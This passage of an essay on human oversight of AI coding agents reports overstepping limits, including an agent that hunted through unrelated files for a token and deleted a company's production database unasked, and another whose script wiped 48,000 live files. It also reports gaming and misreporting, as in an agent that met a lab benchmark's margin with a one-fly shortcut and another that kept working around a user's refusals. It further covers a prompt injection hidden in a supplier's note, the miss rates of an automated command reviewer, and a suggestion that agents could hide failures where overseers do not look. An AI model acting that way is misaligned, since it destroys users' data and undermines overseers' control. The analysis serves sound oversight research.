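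Treating the actions as independent, with the same value of *p* for each, is a simplification. Deleting a folder, for example, is much riskier than listing its contents. Suppose that 95 of the 100 actions carry no risk and the other five each have a 16% chance of harm. The average is still 0.8%, and the chance of at least one harmful action rises only slightly, to 58%, but now only five actions need a check.

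The result changes far more if harmful actions come in clusters. Suppose one run in 125 starts from a bad misunderstanding that makes every action harmful, and all other runs are fine. The average is still 0.8% per action, but the chance of any harm in a given run falls from 55% to 0.8%. When a run does go wrong, though, the user gets a hundred harmful actions. Real runs presumably lie somewhere in between, in which case the simple formula overestimates how often runs go wrong and underestimates the harm when they do.

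One cause of clustering is that an agent's wrong conclusion at step 10 becomes part of the model's input at step 11. On the office manager's server, the agent adopted "unchanged for two years" as its test for a useless file. The search, the move and the deletion all applied that test correctly, so an observer who judged each of these steps by the one before it would have found nothing wrong.

An attempt to repair a mistake can do more harm than the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an earlier error. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend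 to keep going. This is one company's impression, published just after an agent had deleted a customer's database on its platform. It also has exceptions, since Knight's engineers made things worse while trying to fix them, and the agent that deleted the 48,000 files stopped and reported the damage.

The formula still holds for the chance of a *first* error, which depends only on the actions before it and so isn't affected by errors that cause further errors. Those errors affect how much damage follows, which the formula does not measure.

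### What one credential can open

*N*, the ceiling on the damage, is often higher than the user thinks. Software gets access to another system with a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a password for programs). Whoever holds a token can do everything it permits, regardless of why its owner created it. People leave tokens in files on their computers, and an agent that can read those files can use the tokens. Such an agent can therefore reach everything that its user's files give access to, and few users have ever listed what that includes.

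Wide reach also makes damage harder to notice. A user will find out within minutes if an agent breaks the program they are working on, but damage elsewhere may go unnoticed until someone needs what was broken. The office manager might not notice the forty contracts are gone until a dispute three years later, and by then the company may have overwritten any backup that contained them.

Even a deliberate check can mislead. InternetUA reports that after the 48,000 files were deleted, Git, the program that kept the project's history, could still list thousands of file names because its index had survived, but the contents were gone. Someone who glanced at that list would have concluded that the files were safe.

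### PocketOS: a database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that those firms depended on. Replit's coding agent had already deleted a user's live database in 2025, but PocketOS and Railway, which hosted its database, have both described this loss in unusual detail. Crane gives the PocketOS founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's.

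The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a cloud storage disk. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

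The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume.

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had found the problem and written publicly to Railway's chief executive. That is still up to 67 times as long as the deletion took. Someone watching the agent during the deletion could hardly have done better, because a single command did all the damage and could not be interrupted partway through. They would have had a better chance to intervene earlier, while the agent was searching unrelated files for a token, if they had recognised that search as a warning sign.

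The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the outage at 30 hours.

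Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote the post. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token effectively grants full access. Abdelwahab says the company offered narrower ones, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token on its site gave it more access than the work required. The difference matters little to the user, because either way PocketOS stored a token without knowing what it could do.

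Crane also asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a confession. In it, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches the process that led to the command. The rule quoted in the reply is also narrower than the reply implies. It forbids destructive *Git* commands unless the user requests them, but the agent had sent a command to a cloud host. An instruction that lists particular dangers gives little protection against dangers its writer did not think of.

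### The 48,000 files

There is less evidence for the September case. The developer described it in a Reddit post. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the post is no longer online, so only press reports based on it remain. Antipov, whose account is the fullest, says that no one has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost.

The developer was working on software to analyse historical data on stock options, and Claude Code had access to the live project on a Windows computer. The eleventh job was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes, without touching the original files. An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

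The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project. The agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the live project. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project.

The developer found out from the agent's own message, which included the phrase "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026), after the script had finished. The developer's intervention time was therefore at least 103 seconds, and it might have been much longer without the message. An agent that promptly reports its own mistakes shortens the time to notice them, but a report that arrives after the last deletion can only help with recovery.

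Recovering the files looked difficult because the script had also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and the automatic snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps, but neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports that the developer got the files back. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

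### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about five weeks before its premiere. According to unnamed sources, the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the finished episodes, and it had deleted the whole project, along with hundreds of days of work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI.

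TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later blamed the loss on the "human factor", "not AI", and on a backup that hadn't worked. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought this didn't rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, wrote that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

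TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its finding isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence than anonymous sources. This was probably not an AI incident. Neither Landymore nor Priestley says what triggered it, how long it lasted or when it was discovered. The raw footage survived, and editors have to re-edit the season for a 2027 launch.

The false start is a reason for caution about the other cases. Newspapers want to print stories about AIs deleting things, and someone who made the mistake themselves can benefit from blaming an AI. The evidence is stronger for PocketOS because the hosting company, which had good reason to dispute the account, confirmed that an agent had sent the command.

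### Agents outside the bounds of laboratory tests

Agents have surprised specialists as well as ordinary users. In 2026, agents left the bounds of cybersecurity tests at organisations that specialise in studying them. CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, a panel discussion from August, covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also lists Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its own tests and a UK AI Security Institute report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour.

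The panel also discussed the limits of the current rules on incident reporting. If developers had to report both when an agent first did something that nobody had authorised and when a person noticed, researchers could measure how long people take to intervene, rather than infer it from founders' posts and deleted Reddit threads.

### Speed, or permissions and backups?

Most of the people closest to these accidents would say that speed is the wrong thing to worry about. Crane's list of necessary changes includes confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations and backups stored elsewhere, but not slower agents or more watchful users. In the case of the 48,000 files, Reddit users said the developer should have kept a remote copy. On this view, an agent is just a new way to trigger old weaknesses, and a person who typed the same command would also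 have lost the database in nine seconds.

The Swedish season supports this view most clearly. If TV4 is right, a human error and a failed backup destroyed the finished episodes, and no agent was involved.

PocketOS supports it too, and more strongly than Crane's own post does, because an off-site backup eventually reversed the whole loss. But the case also suggests that the speed of the damage is hard to separate from the safeguards in place. Railway waited 48 hours before finalizing a deletion that a customer made through its website, but deleted a volume immediately when a program sent the same request directly. With the 48-hour delay, Crane would easily have had the ten minutes needed. The nine seconds were partly a result of Railway's design, and Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

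If the objection is right and permissions and backups decide the outcome, the person with the off-switch was never much of a safeguard, and nobody should rely on that person when deciding how much access to give an agent. The weaknesses are also harder to find than the objection implies. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and TV4 apparently learned that its backup was broken only when it needed the backup. The token had sat in its file without causing trouble until an agent searched for a way to delete a volume. A human engineer with the same staging problem would probably have asked a colleague first.

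A current remote copy of the 48,000 files would have limited the damage to a lost afternoon. But the agent needed permission to delete files to do the job, and only a fairly precise restriction would have allowed deletion in the mirror but not through its junctions. The script's speed is not an argument against agents as such, since a script written by a person runs just as fast. But the agent did shorten the time between writing the script and running it. A careful programmer might have used that time to try the script on a small folder, though it's unclear how often programmers are that careful, and plenty of them would have missed the junctions.

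The objection fails for Knight Capital. The router had permission to send orders because that was its purpose, and no backup can restore money lost in completed trades. A limit on the number of orders would have helped, but that is itself a limit on speed and volume. Time mattered in a way it did not for PocketOS. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the router after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million instead of $460 million.

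Whether preparation can make up for a slow human response depends on the kind of action. Most of the 2026 accidents involved deleted data, which is easy to copy beforehand, so it can be restored. Trades, payments and messages affect other people as soon as they go out. If the office manager's agent had sent the wrong letter to 4,000 customers, a backup of the server would not have stopped them from reading it.

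## Does asking for approval catch the dangerous action?

Nobody can recall a letter that has already reached 4,000 customers, so any check has to come before the agent sends it. A permission prompt does, and the agent's speed stops being a problem because it waits for as long as the person needs. Whether the prompt prevents harm then depends on whether the person recognises a bad request. In a test of more than a thousand people, most failed to recognise one.

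### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, together with its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no harm.

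The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer that stands in for the user in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
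|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

So 110 commands, about a tenth, got past both the tester and the reviewer. Together the two would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the reviewer would have stopped alone. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5.2% of the commands the reviewer allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. The 5.2% is a rough figure because it is based on six refusals, but it suggests that people also found it hard to recognise the commands the reviewer missed as dangerous.

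Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, not much more than the 3% of *all* prompts that Claude Code's real users refuse. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands near the beginning.

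The 13.6% rate may not apply to all users. Anthropic sells the agent, built the reviewer and published the figures to justify a change it was making. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish people who never read prompts from people who read some of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 refusals may have had little to do with the danger. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, and closing it would take a very different group of users.

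The study compares the reviewer with typical users, who may not be careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, acknowledges that someone who carefully approves every action might be less safe after switching to the reviewer. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sound advice only for people who read what they approve.

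### When bad requests are common

People did much better in two smaller studies, which also gave them an easier job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately stopped 59.6% of those seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of those.

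Bad requests made up 39% of requests in Yan's study and 50% in the one by Hossain and colleagues. Sessions in both studies were short, and the participants had nothing to do except judge requests. Anthropic's testers met one bad request among many harmless ones while they had coding to do, which is much closer to how people use agents. The people and the actions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Some of the unwanted actions in Yan's study were also hardly dangerous: 88% of the participants who approved actions one by one allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

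Yan also had a separate group write rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. This group stopped about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than the people who had no rules and answered every prompt. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like the cautious middle option. Participants felt firmly in control under every arrangement, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that the approvals are working.

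### What users approve in their own work

In real use, people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's August figure. People could be reading carefully and still approve this often, since a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of requests if 99% are harmless. The rate is worrying mainly because people in the tester study also approved harmful requests.

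Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that allows some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code, which is almost as permissive because an agent can put any code into a Python script. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

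*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few cases involved both). The reports can't show how often a careful reader would have prevented the harm.

Users describe their own habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting, and another said that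 clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

More than three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people really did this, more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups differ and a person can read a command carefully without understanding it. But people who answer a survey about permissions probably care about them more than most, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

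Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is consistent with the tester study but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a percentage of flagged sessions doesn't give the rate of harm in all sessions.

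### Plans and single actions

People rejected 39% of plans but 3% of single actions. That gap is only weak evidence that they read plans closely, but there are other reasons to think their judgement is more useful at the planning stage.

Users reviewing a plan can apply knowledge that the agent lacks, such as which old files the company must keep. They can also object to an action altogether, whereas refusing a command blocks only one way of carrying it out. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

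Plans are also infrequent enough for users to read. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how often coding agents consult their users, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, and the survey measured users' preferences, which may differ from what keeps them safe.

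Approving plans would probably not have prevented the two best-documented deletions of 2026. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete a volume only after it had started work, so a plan to fix a credential mismatch in the test environment would have looked fine. In the case of the 48,000 files, the plan was what the developer wanted, to rebuild a copy of the project without touching the originals, and the fault was in how a script handled links. People reading a plan can reject a bad goal or method, but they can't see a mistake that the agent has yet to make. The tester study doesn't show how well people spot even the dangers that are visible in a plan, because the vendor planted its dangerous commands only in permission prompts.

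### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Experts might make up for these weaknesses. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and all used agents for work at least once a week. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced companies because they reasoned that others would face the same difficulties more severely.

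The developers put most of their effort in before and after the run and rarely watched the agent live. Beforehand, they wrote instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They often split a large task into small pieces so that each result would be easier to test. Afterwards, they reviewed what the agent had produced, and they talked about this work most.

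Developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change something like a font size. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, the developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

Faced with this much reading, they took shortcuts:

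- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The last habit is the most troubling, because it means people check least where they are least able to judge. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Relying on tests is easier to defend if a person has checked that the tests capture what the software should do. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

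Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some developers kept to a stricter standard. One read and approved every line of code meant for serious use. But the study is exploratory. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the findings rely on the developers' own accounts of their habits. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary than it would be for a run lasting hours. The study can't establish how common each shortcut is, but it shows that experience doesn't prevent them.

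### Why people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic's study measured how often people missed the dangerous command, but not why they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues draw several possible causes from decades of automation research, and more than one probably contributes.

Approval fatigue develops because careful reading almost never finds a dangerous action. Suppose a user answers 100 prompts a day and a dangerous one turns up every 20 working days. Only one prompt in 2,000 then needs careful reading. A user who learns from this experience will start to approve prompts without reading them carefully. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees describe this, including one who worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

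Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A permission prompt can work as a suggestion, because the user knows that the agent chose the action for a reason and has probably been right so far. This bias can affect people who aren't tired, so it may help explain why even testers near the start of a session approved most of the dangerous commands.

A related effect is anchoring, in which people lean towards the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt always shows the agent's proposal first. A manager asked which files the company can do without would have to look through them, but a manager asked "Delete the temporary folder?" may say yes without looking.

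Even an alert and sceptical user may lack situation awareness, which means understanding what is going on and what it implies for the next step. By its sixtieth tool call, an agent is acting on results that the user hasn't followed. In an example from Hossain and colleagues' study of this problem, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, and it later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. To refuse it, the user has to know where the file's contents came from.

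Sometimes even a careful reader can't spot the danger from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, explains why these difficulties may grow as the technology improves. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The operator's skills fade, and the operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has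 to step in suddenly can't prepare this way.

Managers who wanted operators to pay attention made them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. It is even easier to click "approve" without noticing what is being approved. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get any practice.

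The comparison with agents has limits, because Bainbridge's operator might have to take over a failing plant and steer it back to safety, which demands far more skill than refusing a request. Refusing a permission prompt usually causes nothing worse than a delay. But the user still has to recognise the one request that should be refused, and a more reliable agent gives the user fewer chances to practise that.

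### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues take this old problem further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, developers can't test every sequence of actions before release, so somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. That person has to stay attentive, know the task and understand what the agent has done so far. Long use of automated systems weakens all of these, so oversight gradually reduces the abilities it depends on unless developers and employers actively protect them.

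This claim covers two processes with very different amounts of evidence. One is that people lose attention over minutes or hours. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study fits this well, as do users' accounts of clicking through prompts.

The other is the loss of skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI, such as an observational study of doctors who used it in colonoscopies and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used it to write essays. Those people were using AI to help with a task, not supervising an agent that acted by itself. Developers who stop writing code may plausibly become worse at judging it, and the people whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt distant from code they hadn't written. But they were describing their understanding of particular programs, and the interviews didn't measure a loss of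 ability. The interviews also aren't wholly separate support, since Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

The most speculative part of the argument is the feedback loop through training on users' approvals. The loop starts when tired or hurried people approve things they haven't examined, which is well supported. It then requires somebody to treat those approvals as a sign of success, which is at least realistic. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often judge deployed agents by how often users reject their work. Salerno and colleagues describe permission systems that use a person's past decisions to predict future ones, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than a preference. If a developer had used the answers in Anthropic's study as training labels, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labeled acceptable.

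Beyond that point, the effect of such labels on agents is conjecture. Chatbots are a precedent, since people tend to prefer the ones that flatter them, and training on those preferences can reinforce the flattery. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those places. Even without a measured case, developers already have reason enough not to count an approval as evidence of quality unless they have some independent sign that the user was paying attention. One method Mitchell and colleagues propose is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them, which is close to what Anthropic's vendor did.

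### Adaptation, better prompts and better agents

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas a person who is supposed to authorise an agent's actions has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the effects. The reply about search engines is fair, but the objection is partly right. People are adapting, but they do it by no longer reading permission prompts or by switching them off. Some also put their effort where it is more useful, as the experienced developers did when they set limits in advance and argued over the plan. So adaptation may well improve oversight overall without making people good at answering a hundred prompts a day.

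Another objection is that the prompts are badly designed and better ones will solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues provide the best test of this. They gave four groups of 20 people the same kinds of requests with different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
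| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information therefore cut harmful approvals by more than half. Most of the gain came from showing more facts. The best design beat the plain log by about eight percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this objection. They reply that users seldom study explanations, that an explanation can itself anchor their judgment, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

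The results support both sides. Prompts can clearly be much better than they are, and a user who sees only a short description doesn't have a fair chance to judge the request. But people with the best design still approved about one harmful request in four, even though half of all the requests they saw were harmful and they had only twelve to judge. Decisions also took twice as long with the better prompt. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, which gives a busy user a strong reason to switch the prompts off. Better prompts are most likely to help if the agent shows few of them.

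The last objection is that oversight will matter less as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes progress nobody has yet demonstrated, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those people are too tired to judge well. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight on the promise of better alignment, but they are a weaker defence of the permission prompt, which currently stops few dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers let through 910 of 1,053. Without a tester, all 1,053 would have gone through, about 16% more. An agent that attempted 14% fewer dangerous actions would fully offset the loss of a typical tester.

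That calculation assumes that the remaining dangerous actions are no worse than the ones that disappeared and that someone can measure the improvement reliably. User approvals don't help measure it, because most people approve dangerous commands as well as safe ones.

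## Can someone who only watches stop an agent in time?

A user who switches off the permission prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it, which puts a human on the loop. The user doesn't have to click anything while the run goes well. But the agent no longer waits for approval, so the user has to notice a problem, understand it and stop the run before the harm is done. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often than beginners do, but very little evidence shows whether users interrupt in time.

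### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, and from its public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. The API sample contains 998,481 tool calls, but Anthropic sees each one in isolation and can't reconstruct the run it came from.

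In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which most people can sit through. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

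That is plausible, but the study's footnotes contain other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code's default settings also steered beginners towards approving each action, so part of the change may reflect the product's design.

The averages also don't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. As auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. If the interruption rate depended only on whether the prompts were on, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with the prompts off and 1% with them on to produce those figures. At the other extreme, experienced users with the prompts off might never interrupt, while those with the prompts on interrupt 15% of turns. Both patterns fit the published figures if sessions have similar numbers of turns. Separate rates for the two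 groups would show which group interrupts more.

More recent evidence suggests that many users don't watch closely. In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of respondents said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said following an agent's reasoning too closely turns a person from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Constant watching would also take up a large part of the working week, because people in a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 spent an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code.

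The February figures on auto-approval no longer describe beginners accurately, because auto mode has since become the default on most plans. Many beginners now start with the kind of auto-approval that experienced users used to adopt after hundreds of sessions.

In the API data, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If at most 73% of the calls had a human involved, at least 27% did not, and those could include all of the irreversible actions.

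People were also less involved in harder tasks, where an agent's work is more difficult to follow. A person had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more independence.

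All these figures cover one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic often couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls, and its results are unusually easy to test before anyone relies on them.

### What would show that a stop came in time

An interruption rate measures how often users stop an agent, but not what those stops prevented. To judge whether a stop came in time, a researcher would need to know when the first harmful action began, when the user interrupted and how much harm was still avoidable. The researcher would also need data on the runs that nobody interrupted but should have.

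Anthropic published none of this, but it had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. Much of this is ordinary collaboration. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but a manager's "leave the contracts alone" would count as a correction whether or not the files were already gone.

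The number of times people intervene is a poor measure of safety, because either a rise or a fall could reasonably be good news. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company takes that fall as a sign that the agent needs less help, and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring.

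Researchers could get better evidence by adapting the study that planted dangerous commands in permission prompts. They could plant a harmful action in a simulated run that the user only watches, then record how many seconds pass before the user stops it and how much the agent would have done by then. Some runs would have to be harmless, since a person who stops everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

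### What watching requires

Even a user who never looks away may not see the problem. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. They break effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
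- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its final output.
- Control: the user can limit the agent's tools, data and permitted actions.
- Intervention: the user can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that developers still focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

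They also describe three practices that happen at different times. The first, auditing, comes after the run. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

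Auditing agents' messages takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, the messages would take about half an hour to read.

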